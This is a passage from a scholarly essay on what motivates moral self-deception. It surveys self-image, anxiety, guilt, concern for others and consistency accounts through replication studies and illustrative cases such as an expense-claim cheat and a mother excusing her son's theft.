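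Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, using a procedure approved by the original researchers. The main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 of the laboratories. Those who recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more grids than those who listed books, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. In seven laboratories the difference went in the same direction as in the original study, but the researchers could not distinguish it from zero in any of them. They also found no sign that the reminder worked better where participants were more religious.

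Recalling the Ten Commandments is therefore very unlikely to have anything like the effect first reported. The replication is less informative about the theory as a whole, because participants may hardly have cheated at all, which would have left little cheating for a reminder to reduce. Without the reminder, people who could exaggerate claimed only 0.15 more grids than people who could not, a difference compatible with zero. The gap rose to 0.56 when the researchers compared claims with the number of grids they could verify, as the original study had done, but this might only mean that some honest participants had forgotten to circle their answers. Verschuere and colleagues recommended that future tests use tasks in which cheating is unmistakable. In the University of Amsterdam's *Do moral reminders really reduce cheating* (2018), the replication team called the theory "very appealing" but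 asked for more replications to find out how reliable its evidence is.

Other findings fit the claim that people cheat less than they could. Verschuere and colleagues mention an experiment in which people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The average report was 3.63, compared with the 3.5 expected from honest reports and the 6 that everyone could have claimed. But the average would be the same if about one person in 20 always reported a 6 and everyone else told the truth, so such an average does not show that ordinary people cheat a little and excuse it.

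Another die experiment gives better evidence that excuses matter. Moore describes how Shalvi and colleagues paid people according to their first roll but let some of them roll again. The later rolls did not count, yet people who had them lied more often, especially if one of those rolls was high. Seeing a high number seems to have made it easier to report one. Some people may have known they were lying and only felt less bad about it.

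The broader idea that self-image influences private choices does not depend on the Ten Commandments study. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews many economic experiments and concludes that self-image affects charitable giving, investment choices and even answers to anonymous surveys. The motive behind self-concept maintenance is still plausible, and there is some evidence that people use excuses when they have them. But the claim that people cheat up to the point where they would have to see themselves as dishonest remains a hypothesis.

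### When conscience supplies the motive

Many accounts of morality rely on people's wish to think well of themselves to motivate good behavior. *Conscience, moral motivation, and self-deception* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that some well-known accounts of what ought to motivate us face a "Self-Deception Problem", in which the motive that is supposed to make people act well gives them a motive to deceive themselves instead.

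The problem arises because a belief can satisfy the wish. Bénabou and Henkel represent the simplest version of a concern for self-image as

V = s × f(I)

where I is a person's belief about her own character, f is a function that assigns a higher value to a better belief, and s is how much the matter weighs with her at the time. Her actual character does not appear in the formula. Two people with the same opinion of themselves get the same value from it, even if one of them is honest and the other is not. Acting well serves this motive only because it is usually a good way to keep the belief. When bending the evidence is easier than acting well, the same motive favours bending it.

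A person for whom s is zero has no such reason to deceive herself. If she wants the £60, she writes "client meal", knows that she is cheating and does not mind. Nora needs the story about the unpaid evenings because cheating would bother her. An agent that did not care about being good would therefore lack this motive for self-deception, and might behave worse than Nora while seeing more accurately what it was doing.

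It also follows that a more conscientious person can have a stronger motive to deceive herself, since she has more to lose by admitting a fault. Moore reports a finding by Ehrich and Irwin that gives this some support. Consumers considering a product they liked asked for less information about its ethical qualities when that information mattered to them. This is wilful ignorance rather than self-deception, but people who did not care would have had no reason to avoid the information.

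But the effect need not keep growing the more someone cares about honesty. A colleague of Nora's might care so much that he couldn't enjoy the £60 with even a small doubt left, so he would pay for the dinner himself. Self-deception about an act is most tempting to someone who cares enough to need an excuse but not so much that a weak one leaves him uneasy. The colleague may be more likely to deceive himself about his motives than about the act. The rule about private meals doesn't settle why he paid, so he can easily suppose that he paid purely out of honesty.

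The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 2022 that the motive to see ourselves as morally good obstructs moral self-knowledge. Someone who wants to know whether she is good has to judge her own conduct, and she has a large stake in the verdict. She can also produce new evidence whenever she likes, by doing something to convince herself that she is a certain kind of person. Economists and psychologists call this self-signalling, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec base their account of self-deception on it in *Self-deception as self-signalling* (2010).

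Moore recounts an older experiment in which Quattrone and Tversky told participants that the time they could keep an arm in very cold water indicated how healthy their hearts were. Some heard that a long time was a good sign, and others that a short time was. When they tried again, 71 per cent changed their times in the favourable direction, and most denied having tried to. Some of them had endured extra pain to produce evidence of a healthy heart, which was worthless because they had produced it on purpose. Batson's participants may have tossed the coin for a similar reason.

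Holton's *Addiction, Self-Signalling and the Deep Self* describes the same trap in people with addictions. An addict can easily give himself apparent evidence either that his addiction is too strong to escape or that he has no real addiction. Either way, he has no reason to try to stop. Holton suggests that the most effective protection is to avoid self-signalling altogether. The moral equivalent would be to think about one's actions themselves instead of using them to prove what sort of person one is.

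### Doing right and being good

This suggests a reply to the Self-Deception Problem. Wanting to do right is different from wanting to be a good person, and only the second wish is about oneself. If Nora wants her firm to get what it is owed, a false belief that it owes her £60 makes her more likely to fail without noticing, so this motive gives her a reason to look for her mistakes. Batson and Collins (2011), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, draw a related distinction between moral integrity, where a person's ultimate goal is to be moral, and moral hypocrisy, where the goal is to appear moral.

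The reply is correct about the two aims, so an agent could care about morality without having the motive that Batson studied. It is less reassuring about people, since Batson reported that his experiments had produced little evidence of moral integrity. Sie objects that he recognised integrity only in people who acted on a principle they had stated beforehand. People may also find it hard to tell which aim they have, because most who want to be good would like to believe that they care about doing right for its own sake, which is itself a flattering belief.

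Even an agent who cared only about doing right might find a use for a false self-image. Bénabou and Henkel point out that a favourable self-image can be useful as well as pleasant, because people who believe in their own dedication find it easier to persevere. A hospice volunteer might get through a difficult winter because she thinks she is more devoted than she is. The belief helps her patients, but she is deceiving herself if she keeps it by forgetting the shifts she skipped.

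## Anxiety, guilt and fear as the motive

If Nora had admitted to herself that she was cheating, she would have thought less of herself and felt guilty. The two usually come together, but a drug that numbed her guilt would not have changed what she thought of her own honesty. Some philosophers think people deceive themselves to avoid the painful feeling. This view has some experimental support. After acting against their attitudes, people change them less if they can blame their discomfort on a pill. If a painful feeling is always needed, an agent that felt nothing would have no motive for self-deception, whatever else it wanted.

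Lauria and Preissmann (2018), in *What Does Emotion Teach Us About Self-Deception?*, use "affectivism" for the general view that emotion or affect is indispensable to self-deception and that desire alone does not explain it. Affect is broader than emotion and includes quick, often unnoticed reactions to something as good or bad for oneself. Their opening example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens has given his life to serving Lord Darlington, and when he hears that his master sympathises with the Nazis, he dismisses it as nonsense. The truth would have devastated him, and he faces it only years later, when much of his life is gone.

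Stevens also wanted to see himself as a perfect butler, so his story does not separate distress from self-image as motives. Barnes's case of the mother who cannot face her husband's abuse of their daughter separates them more clearly.

### Relief from anxiety

Mark Johnston proposed in 1988 that self-deception works to reduce anxiety. A person wants something to be true and is anxious that it is not. She comes to believe it, without planning to, because believing it relieves the anxiety. Johnston called this process a mental tropism, by analogy with a plant turning towards the light.

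Barnes developed the idea in a 1997 book. On her account, an anxious desire causes the belief, and the belief serves to reduce the anxiety. The two can be about different things. For example, Nora is anxious about whether she is honest, and the belief that calms her is about what the firm owes her. Barnes added that self-deceivers underestimate how much avoiding anxiety helps sustain their belief.

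This account helps explain why people often don't deceive themselves about things they want to be true, which critics raise as a difficulty for any theory based on motives. In an example from the philosopher William Talbott, Bill is driving and notices that his brake pedal feels soft. He badly wants the car to be working, but he pulls over and checks. Johnston and Barnes can say that telling himself the brakes were fine would not have calmed Bill, because he would still have been driving a car that might not stop.

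Lauria and Preissmann reply with a case in which one person refuses the available relief. Don is accused of treason, and the evidence is ambiguous but suggests he is guilty. His parents, Juliet and Mark, are equally anxious for him to be innocent, and neither can do anything to help. Juliet persuades herself that he is innocent. Mark concludes that he is guilty and goes on suffering. Since the comforting belief would have relieved both equally, the prospect of relief cannot explain why only Juliet adopted it.

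The example works only because Lauria and Preissmann stipulate that the parents are alike in every relevant way. Two real parents would probably differ in something, such as how much practice they had in facing bad news. Even with that stipulation, the example shows only that anxiety is not enough to produce self-deception. Juliet might still have needed her anxiety to deceive herself, and it would take an example of a self-deceiver without anxiety to show that it is unnecessary.

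### Emotion as a filter on evidence

Emotion might matter because it affects how people weigh evidence, whether or not the resulting belief brings relief. Lauria, Preissmann and Clément (2016), in *Self-deception as affective coping*, develop this idea with a familiar philosophical example. Sam comes home late with lipstick on his collar, and his wife Mary believes his story about the trains. They suggest that Mary quickly and automatically evaluates the stain by what it would mean for her. This evaluation filters the evidence and may even distract her before she consciously notices the stain.

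They take the idea from the appraisal theory of emotion, which explains emotions as the result of rapid evaluations of a situation in the light of one's goals. People feel fear, for instance, when they appraise something as dangerous but possible to escape. According to Lauria and Preissmann, a person who meets evidence against something she wants to be true will deceive herself only if she:

1. takes the unwelcome evidence to be ambiguous;
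2. senses that the truth would seriously damage her well-being;
3. thinks there is little she can do about it, or that acting would cost her a great deal;
4. responds positively to the welcome possibility and to the evidence for it.

Evidence for the role of ambiguity includes an experiment in which Sloman and colleagues told people that their performance in tracking dots on a screen reflected their intelligence. Participants deceived themselves about their performance only when the feedback was vague. Chance and colleagues let people see the answers to one test and then asked them to predict their scores on a second. People overestimated their scores, even though they could see that the second test came without answers. Lauria and colleagues suggest that these people may have told themselves they had known the answers all along, which they could believe because people can't easily tell what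 they would have known without looking.

The evidence about control comes from medicine. Dawson and colleagues found that people were less likely to want a diagnosis, or more information about a disease, when told it was untreatable. The disease's treatability affected their interest more than its severity did. Lauria and colleagues acknowledge that this is avoidance of information rather than self-deception, but they think the two may have similar causes.

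The low-control condition fits some moral cases well. Lauria and colleagues mention the denial of genocide, where people may find their responsibility unbearable and have no adequate way to put things right. Anyone who has done something irreversible is in a milder form of this position. But the condition fits badly when a person deceives herself about something she has not yet done. Nora could have removed the threat to her conscience by deleting one line from a form, which would have cost her £60. If that counts as low control, hardly anyone has high control. Butler's ambitious man and Smith's man in the grip of a passion could also have stopped. The condition therefore seems to fit self-deception about misfortunes and past wrongs better than self-deception about what one is about to do.

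The four appraisals also don't explain the difference between Don's parents, because Mark makes all of them and still believes his son is guilty. Lauria and Preissmann look for the explanation in the brain.

One mechanism Lauria and Preissmann use is the somatic marker, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed to explain how feelings guide decisions. His patient "Elliott", who had damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, could describe the consequences of his options well but made terrible decisions. Damasio thought Elliott lacked the bodily reactions that make most people drop a bad option before they have thought it through. In a gambling task with good and bad decks of cards, healthy people's skin begins to react before bad choices, and they start to avoid the bad decks before they can say why. Lauria and Preissmann suggest that a similar reaction makes self-deceivers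 drop distressing evidence.

The other mechanism is dopamine, a chemical messenger that the brain releases when it anticipates a reward. Dopamine draws attention to signs that a desired thing is coming, and the prefrontal cortex normally restrains its effects. In addiction this restraint weakens, and drug cues become almost impossible to ignore. Lauria and Preissmann propose that self-deception occurs when dopamine activity outweighs both the prefrontal restraint and the negative bodily signals. They would expect this state in Juliet's brain but not in Mark's.

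Several findings suggest that emotion motivates self-deception. Peterson and colleagues found that people who score high on self-deception questionnaires have more trouble taking in information that conflicts with what they want, and keep using strategies that work against them. Before the 2004 election, Westen and colleagues scanned the brains of American partisans as they read unflattering facts about their own candidates. The partisans did not accept the facts, and they showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area associated with somatic markers. Sharot and colleagues found that dopamine strengthens people's bias towards optimism.

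These studies support the claim that affect is involved in motivated thinking, but they do not establish the mechanism. Damasio's theory is about how people choose actions, and Lauria and colleagues extend it to evidence partly by analogy. They propose that the bodily signal helps to remove unwelcome evidence, whereas Peterson and colleagues interpreted their results as showing that self-deceivers receive the signal and ignore it. Activity in a brain region could fit either account. People can also be optimistic about the future without believing something against their evidence. None of these studies examined how people judge their own moral conduct.

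Lauria and Preissmann concede that they cannot say when dopamine will prevail. They reply, reasonably, that nobody should expect a theory of self-deception to predict every case. But without some independent measurement, saying that Mark's dopamine did not prevail adds little to saying that he did not deceive himself.

It is also unclear whether the filters are feelings. Lauria and Preissmann leave open whether the appraisals are emotions or only ingredients of emotions, which a person may never experience as an emotion. They call them affective because the appraisals evaluate a situation against the person's goals. In that sense, an agent could have affect without feeling anything, if it had goals and responded to information according to whether the information helped or threatened them. The theory describes how human brains may do this, but it gives no reason to think that every possible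 self-deceiver must have dopamine or a body that reacts to bad news.

### Guilty against the evidence

The idea that people deceive themselves for comfort is hardest to defend when the belief is uncomfortable. Ruth works in Nora's office and claims £12 for lunch with a client. The rules allow it, the client's name is on the receipt, and her manager has approved it. But she remembers that they spent half the meal talking about their children, and over the next few days she becomes convinced that she has stolen from the firm. She decides her manager was just being kind and reads the rule about business meals far more strictly than anyone else does, even though she would be very relieved to learn that she was innocent.

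Ruth treats her evidence much as Nora does but reaches the opposite verdict. If a motive is responsible, this is twisted self-deception. However, a strict upbringing might instead have taught her a mistaken standard that she applies to everyone. If she thinks it acceptable for a colleague to claim for the same lunch, that would suggest a motive.

Ruth's belief makes her more anxious about whether she is honest, so the simple form of the relief theory fails. Barnes answered that such a belief may relieve anxiety about something else. In her example, John is anxious about what his friend George thinks of him, because George often turns down his requests but always helps John's wife, Mary. John persuades himself that George and Mary are having an affair. He hates the idea, but it lets him explain George's helpfulness to Mary without concluding that George thinks less of him. Ruth might similarly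 be anxious that she is becoming as careless about money as some of her colleagues. Someone who agonises over £12 is hardly careless, so condemning herself for the lunch may reassure her about her character.

Such explanations will sometimes be right, but Lauria and Preissmann doubt that there is always a second anxiety. In their example, Sally is so afraid that her friend Penelope has cancer that she comes to believe it, and it is hard to see what other worry this belief could soothe. Research on anxious people gives the doubt some support. They notice threats faster than others and interpret ambiguous evidence as threatening, which tends to leave them more anxious generally. Lauria and Preissmann also object that Barnes makes twisted self-deception a disguised form of the ordinary kind, since John ends up believing what he most wants to believe, that George respects him.

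Barnes also answered that an unwelcome belief may bring relief later by making the person act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone anxious about fire who becomes convinced that she left the stove on, goes back to check, and can then relax. Similarly, Ruth might repay the £12 and sleep well. But the belief helps her only by keeping her worried until she acts, so its function could just as well be to keep her vigilant, with relief as a by-product. Relief looks even less like the explanation if she repays the £12 and immediately starts to worry about a taxi receipt.

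The philosopher Elisabetta Galeotti gives anxiety a different role. In *Straight and Twisted Self-Deception* (2016), she counts both kinds as self-deception but rejects Mele's single explanation for them. As Lauria and Preissmann describe her view, people in both cases become anxious when they appraise the evidence, and then judge which mistake would be worse. In the ordinary kind, they look for confirmation of what they hope. In the twisted kind, they fix on the worst possibility and ignore how unlikely it is. Lauria and Preissmann reply that both mechanisms can operate in the same case. Ruth fixes on the worst possibility and also looks for confirmation of it.

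Lauria and Preissmann explain twisted cases with the same components, but here the negative signals outweigh dopamine and frontal restraint. Ruth's hunch that she has done wrong feels to her like evidence that she has. This explanation fits what psychologists know about anxious people, and it does not require the belief to comfort her. But Lauria and Preissmann still cannot predict whether a frightened person will end up like Juliet or like Sally.

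In Mele's explanation, self-deception does not have to bring relief. Ruth thinks it would be much worse to believe wrongly that she is innocent of theft than to believe wrongly that she is guilty, so she demands far more evidence of her innocence than of her guilt. Anxiety may make the first mistake seem so much worse, but a person could also think so for some other reason.

Nelkin (2012), in *Responsibility and Self-Deception*, argues that a desire to hold the belief motivates both kinds of self-deception, and that this differs from a desire for the belief to be true. A jealous husband may want to believe his wife is unfaithful, so that he is never caught off guard, while desperately wanting her to be faithful. Ruth, likewise, may want to believe she is guilty because the belief keeps her careful. Nora wants to believe the firm owes her money, and she would also be glad if it did.

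Nelkin restricts the motive in this way because she thinks motivated error is a much wider category than self-deception. Otis likes to have an opinion about everything. When someone asks him whether the 1991 Atlanta Braves would have beaten the 1999 New York Yankees, he picks out some statistics, ignores others and concludes that the Braves would have won. His desire for an opinion has biased his thinking, but he had no desire to believe in a Braves win in particular, so Nelkin does not think he has deceived himself. Her restriction also explains why young children do not seem to deceive themselves, since a desire to hold a belief requires some ability to think about one's own mind.

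Mele replied with the example of two jealous husbands, Jack and John, who have similar evidence, distort it in similar ways and wrongly conclude that their wives are unfaithful. Jack wants to believe this, while John only wants to avoid wrongly believing that his wife is innocent. Mele argued that if Jack is self-deceived, John very plausibly is too. Nelkin answered that self-deception has no sharp boundaries and that John is at best a borderline case. On this view, John seems close to Jack only because his desire is also about what to believe.

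Ruth could easily be like John. She might wish she could stop believing in her guilt, but be unable to risk excusing herself wrongly. It seems odd to call her only a borderline case of self-deception when she treats the evidence exactly as she would if she wanted the belief. Galeotti also worries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that wanting to believe something regardless of whether it is true seems close to incoherent, even as an unconscious desire. The husband in Nelkin's example makes such a desire less strange, because believing the worst is obviously useful to him.

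Barnes requires anxiety, while Mele and Nelkin require only a motive, although both can allow that anxiety usually gives the motive its strength in people like Ruth. Which of them is right about the borderline cases matters less to the question of whether a feeling is necessary.

### What emotion adds to desire

Mele has also considered three hypotheses about what emotions contribute to self-deception. He argues that one of them, the anxiety-reduction hypothesis, is false. On this hypothesis, the function of self-deception is to reduce present anxiety. Ruth's case counts against it because her present anxiety rises. According to Lauria and Preissmann, Mele has also raised the problem that, in ordinary self-deception, a desire may bias people into reinterpreting threatening evidence before they become anxious at all. Nora, for example, might immediately read the rule on private meals as aimed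 at serious fraud and never feel anxious.

A defender of the anxiety account can say that Nora was unconsciously anxious. She could not have reinterpreted the rule unless something in her had identified it as a threat, and identifying threats is what anxiety does. Lauria and Preissmann accept this reply for the sake of argument. But a smoke alarm detects smoke without being anxious, so detecting a threat cannot be enough for anxiety. If "anxiety" is to mean a feeling, or a state that at least tends to produce one, there must be some sign of it other than the biased belief it is supposed to explain, such as a racing pulse or a sudden wish to change the subject.

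According to the solo emotion hypothesis, emotions sometimes contribute to self-deception without any desire among its significant causes. If Ruth's case were an example, dread would have convinced her of her guilt, and her wish to be honest would have played no significant part. Such a case is hard to identify because most emotions come with desires. Somebody who did not care about being honest would not dread having stolen £12, and a man who did not care whether his wife was faithful would hardly be jealous.

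The direct emotion hypothesis claims less than the solo one, because it allows that a desire may be involved elsewhere in the case. It says that an emotion sometimes contributes something that no desire is contributing at the time, and does so directly rather than through a desire. For example, Ruth may dread having stolen because she wants to be honest, but the dread itself makes the conversation about children stand out in her memory. Mele concludes that the direct hypothesis is defensible, and more so than the solo one, as one would expect of the weaker claim.

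Even if the direct hypothesis is true, it does not make emotion necessary for self-deception, because the hypothesis is only that emotions sometimes do something that desires do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele is open to the possibility that emotion is fundamental in some twisted cases, but he is reluctant to call it essential or even to say that it can always be distinguished from the desires involved.

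### Switching off self-censure

Guilt is the feeling most closely tied to moral self-deception, and the psychologist Albert Bandura gave the best-known account of how people avoid it. He thought most people adopt moral standards as they grow up and follow them partly because they expect to condemn themselves if they do not. People can switch off this self-censure for a particular act while keeping the standard, which Bandura called moral disengagement.

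He described eight ways of doing it. People can give the act a worthy purpose, describe it in harmless words, or compare it with something worse. They can put the responsibility on whoever gave the order, or spread it across a group. They can also play down the harm, regard the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happens to them. Nora can call the dinner a "client meal", compare it with what the directors spend, point out that everybody does it, say that a large firm will never miss £60, or decide that the firm deserves it for not paying her overtime.

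In Bandura's account, the motive is mostly guilt that people expect to feel. If Nora's excuse works, she never feels it. This makes the theory more plausible than one in which she must already be suffering before she looks for an excuse, but it also makes the motive harder to observe. The motive still depends on feeling, because the expectation of guilt would not motivate someone who did not find guilt painful.

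Moral disengagement can occur without self-deception. A soldier whose officers have always told him that the enemy are vermin may believe it because he has heard nothing else. Other people deceived him, and he may have had no motive for believing them. A manager may say "we are restructuring" to keep his staff calm, while knowing what he is doing to them. Disengagement becomes self-deception when the wish to avoid self-censure makes a person accept an excuse that her evidence does not support.

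In 1996, Bandura and his colleagues reported that children who endorsed more of these excuses expected to feel less guilt about doing wrong and were more inclined to aggression. This could be because excuses reduce guilt, or because children who feel little guilt to begin with see less wrong with hurting people and so find the excuses easier to agree with.

### People with little guilt or fear

If guilt and fear drive excuse-making, people who feel little of either should have less reason to make excuses. Psychopathy is the nearest thing to a natural test of this, because people with strong psychopathic traits show little remorse or empathy and often little fear of punishment. They also tend to be impulsive, manipulative and self-important.

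In a 2010 study, Maaike Cima and two colleagues gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. Each dilemma asked whether it would be permissible to harm someone to bring a greater benefit to others. The psychopathic offenders showed the same pattern of judgements as the other two groups, and all three were less willing to permit harm that required physical contact than harm at a distance. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

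One reading of this is that such people don't need excuses. A psychopathic man who steals from his employer can recognise that it is theft and spend the money cheerfully. On this reading, his lack of guilt removes a motive for self-deception, as Bandura's theory would predict.

The study gives this reading only limited support. It compared small groups, so it could have missed modest differences between them. More importantly, its dilemmas were about imaginary people, and a person's judgement of a hypothetical case is little evidence of what he believes about his own conduct. King David, for example, judged the rich man in Nathan's story correctly while deceiving himself about Uriah.

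Questionnaire studies, however, usually find that people with more psychopathic traits score higher on moral disengagement, meaning that they endorse more excuses for doing wrong. If people who feel little guilt readily make excuses, guilt cannot be what drives excuse-making. The tendency to endorse excuses also seems distinct from callousness. In a 2011 study, Elizabeth Shulman and her colleagues followed 1,169 male adolescents who had committed serious offences. The adolescents' offending declined faster when their moral disengagement declined, even after allowing for callous and unemotional traits.

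But people can agree with an excuse on a questionnaire without needing one. One man might agree that it is all right to hit somebody who insults your family because he hit his cousin last week and wants to feel better about it, while another agrees because he sees nothing much wrong with hitting people. They get the same score, but only the first man is making an excuse. The high scores of psychopathic people are therefore compatible with the view that nothing troubles them, since a person who does not care about a rule may see no reason to reject exceptions to it.

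Even if the answer is an excuse, it may not be self-deception. The questionnaire covers conduct in general, so it doesn't show what the person believes about anything he has done, or what evidence he had when he formed that belief. He may have learned the view from his family without wanting it to be true. He may also be lying. An offender has practical reasons to sound justified, especially if he thinks his answers could affect how people treat him, and manipulative people are more likely than most to act on those reasons.

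Psychopathy is also hard to use as a test of whether self-deception needs any emotion at all, because psychopathic people still get angry and many have a very high opinion of themselves. If one of them sincerely believed his victims deserved what he did to them, he might be deceiving himself without guilt or fear, but his motive could still be pride or resentment.

A better test of guilt's role would measure beliefs directly. Researchers could repeat the lawsuit experiment, which paid people for accurate private predictions, and compare participants high and low in psychopathic traits. If those who feel little guilt or fear shifted their predictions as far towards their own side as the others did, that would be strong evidence that neither feeling is necessary for the bias.

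## Motives that are not about oneself

People can deceive themselves on behalf of someone else. Nora and Ruth were judging their own conduct, so it was natural to look for a motive in what they wanted for themselves, but Helen is judging her son's. Tom, who is fourteen, comes home with an expensive phone and says a friend gave it to him. The next day his school rings to say that a classmate's phone is missing and two pupils saw Tom take it from her bag. Helen decides that the pupils have a grudge against him. She remembers how generous his friends have been, and she doesn't ask which of them gave him the phone. By the evening she sincerely believes that he did nothing wrong and that the school is treating him unjustly.

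Commitment to a cause can also lead people to deceive themselves morally. Grace volunteers in a campaign to close a smelter, and her leaflet says that the fumes have given 400 local children asthma. She has read the health survey, which put the number at about 40, but the larger figure gets people to sign the petition. Although she would call an error that large a lie if the smelter's owners made it, she tells herself that the survey must have missed most of the cases and that a wrong number in a good cause does no harm.

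If concern for Tom or for the children can cause self-deception on its own, ego is not necessary. However, Helen may also want to think of herself as a good mother, and Grace may want to think of herself as honest.

### Excusing one's own side

Researchers can reduce the role of self-image by asking people to judge what somebody else did. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno did this in 2007 with 76 participants in four groups. As in Batson's experiments, one person chose an easy task and left a tedious one to someone else. One group made this choice and rated how fair they had been. Another group rated a stranger, secretly working for the researchers, who made the same choice.

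The other two groups estimated how many dots were on a screen. The researchers then gave each participant a meaningless label, "overestimator" or "underestimator". The stranger had the same label as the participant in one group and the opposite label in the other.

Participants rated their own selfish choice as fairer than the stranger's. They also rated a stranger with their own label as fairer than one with the opposite label. In announcing the study, Northeastern University (2007) said that people extend the leniency they show themselves to members of their own group. The label had no bearing on whether the choice was fair, so if it changed people's judgements, those judgements were affected by something other than the evidence.

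The result has not held up well. In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024), Claire Robertson, Madison Akles and Jay Van Bavel repeated the procedure online with 610 Americans. This time the choice was between eight minutes of spotting differences between pictures and 20 minutes of hard logic problems. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants generally thought people with the opposite label had acted as fairly as they had. Only those who said they identified strongly with their label favoured their own group.

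The researchers then used real groups, with 606 Democrats and Republicans in roughly equal numbers. Participants now rated the choices of political opponents as less fair than those of people in their own party. But a Democrat who already believes that Republicans are selfish may judge their choices by that belief without wanting it to be true. Meaningless group labels rule out this explanation, but the effect was mostly absent when the researchers used them. Robertson and colleagues called their evidence mixed, and it gives only modest support to the idea that loyalty by itself biases moral judgement.

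### Whose desire it is, and what it is for

An egoist can object that even a clear result would prove nothing. On this view, Helen denies the theft because she wants Tom to be innocent and would suffer if he were not, so her motive is still self-interest.

Butler answered this kind of argument in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons*, on the love of our neighbour. He distinguished who has a desire from what the desire is for. Helen's desires are all her own, and she feels pleased when they are satisfied. Butler granted this, writing that love of our neighbour is "as really our own affection, as self-love". But if belonging to her were enough to make a desire selfish, every desire would be selfish, and we would learn nothing about Helen by calling her motive selfish. Whether a desire is selfish depends on its object, and the object of Helen's desire is Tom's innocence.

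He added that the pleasure depends on the desire. Food pleases a hungry person, and a stone would not, because she already wants food. Similarly, Helen would be relieved to learn that Tom was innocent because she already cares about him, so she cannot care only about the relief.

The egoist has a better reply. Helen's belief that Tom is innocent does not make him innocent, so it cannot fulfill a wish for his innocence, but it does fulfill a wish for relief. Even if her love for Tom is unselfish, it may therefore seem that only a selfish wish could explain why she deceives herself.

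This assumes that a desire can bias a belief only when holding the belief would satisfy the desire. On Mele's account, the belief need not satisfy the desire. Helen's hope can bias how she treats the evidence even if the belief helps neither her nor Tom, just as the participants in the lawsuit experiment were biased even though it lost them money. The belief may well harm Tom, since he learns that he can steal without consequences.

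This answer isn't necessary in Grace's case, because her false belief helps the cause she cares about. She can quote the figure to strangers with a clear conscience and sound convincing, so the children may benefit from her self-deception even if she never does.

### The extended self

A stronger reply is that Helen's self includes Tom. The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that a man's self, in the widest sense, is everything he can call his, including his children, friends and work, and that he feels dejected when they do badly. In the 1970s, Henri Tajfel and John Turner argued in their social identity theory that people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. On this view, Helen and Grace are protecting themselves when they protect Tom and the campaign.

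Unlike the egoist's first argument, this one could turn out to be false. If people excuse others because they see them as part of themselves, those who identify most strongly should be the most biased. Robertson and colleagues found this pattern with the meaningless labels, but they found no significant difference between strong and weak supporters of political parties. Neither result is decisive, because the researchers could not randomly assign how strongly people identified. People who quickly become attached to the label "overestimator" may differ from others in many ways.

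"Part of herself" can also mean two things. It may mean that Tom's conduct affects what Helen thinks of herself, for example because she believes that only a bad mother raises a thief. Then she is protecting her self-image, and the reply is correct. But it may mean only that she cares about Tom as directly as she cares about herself. In that case "self" means whatever she loves, and the claim that self-deception needs ego says only that people deceive themselves about things that matter to them.

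The two meanings diverge when protecting Tom lowers Helen's opinion of herself. Suppose the police find the classmate's photographs on the phone, so Helen can no longer deny that Tom took it. She now recalls telling him in the spring that they would see about a new phone. She comes to think of this as a promise she broke, and concludes that she drove him to steal and he is hardly to blame. She has distorted the evidence again, but this time she thinks worse of herself so that she can go on thinking well of him. If she were protecting her self-image, she would have done better to blame Tom or his father.

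Concern for another person seems able to motivate moral self-deception without ego. A defender of the view that ego is required could say that Helen secretly admires herself for taking the blame. Some parents may do this, but there is no reason to assume that all do.

These cases are consistent with premise 2 of the argument for immunity, which says that the motive must be ego or emotion. Helen loves Tom and dreads what may happen to him, and Grace is angry about the smelter. An agent without feelings would not have either motive, at least not in the same form.

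### The pressure to be consistent

Wanting one's beliefs and actions to fit together seems to involve neither love nor vanity. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people are motivated to remove inconsistencies among their beliefs, including their beliefs about what they have done. He called two beliefs dissonant when the opposite of one follows from the other. He thought dissonance is unpleasant and drives people to reduce it, much as hunger drives them to eat. They can change one of the beliefs, add others that make the conflict seem smaller, or decide that the matter is unimportant.

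A person can rarely undo something she has done or persuade herself that it never happened, but she can much more easily change her attitude to it. The wish for consistency could therefore lead her to excuse her past conduct even if she has no wish to be flattered.

Festinger and James Carlsmith reported the best-known test in 1959. They gave students an hour of dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students later rated how enjoyable the tasks had really been on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was 1.35 among those paid $1 and −0.05 among those paid $20. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $1, unlike $20, was not an adequate explanation for telling a lie, so the students paid $1 reduced the inconsistency by coming to believe that what they had said was more or less true.

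Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, thought that inconsistency alone could not explain this. A person can tell a lie and believe that lying is wrong without contradiction, since people often do what they think is wrong. The conflict appears when a student also believes he is a decent person who does not mislead others for a dollar. On Aronson's view, dissonance is strongest when an act conflicts with one's view of oneself, so a man who already considered himself a liar would feel little of it.

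Claude Steele went further and argued that people need to see themselves as good and capable overall, and can leave a particular inconsistency unresolved if they meet that need in another way. He and Thomas Liu reported in 1983 that people who had written an essay against their own views changed those views less if they could first express a value that was important to them. Expressing the value did not make the essay any more consistent with their views. A follower of Festinger can answer that it made the essay seem less important, which Festinger had described as one way people reduce dissonance.

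Some findings favour Festinger. In 1962 Aronson and Carlsmith led some participants to expect that they would do badly at a task and then let them do well. When these participants could go over their answers again, they changed many of the correct ones, as though a consistent view of themselves mattered more than a flattering one. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. In 1996 Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues had people taste an unpleasant drink, write that they liked it, and throw the note away. Those who had felt free to refuse rated the drink more highly afterwards, although nobody would read the note. This seems unlikely to have threatened anyone's self-image, though a very scrupulous person might be bothered by even a small private lie.

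### Whether anyone has to feel it

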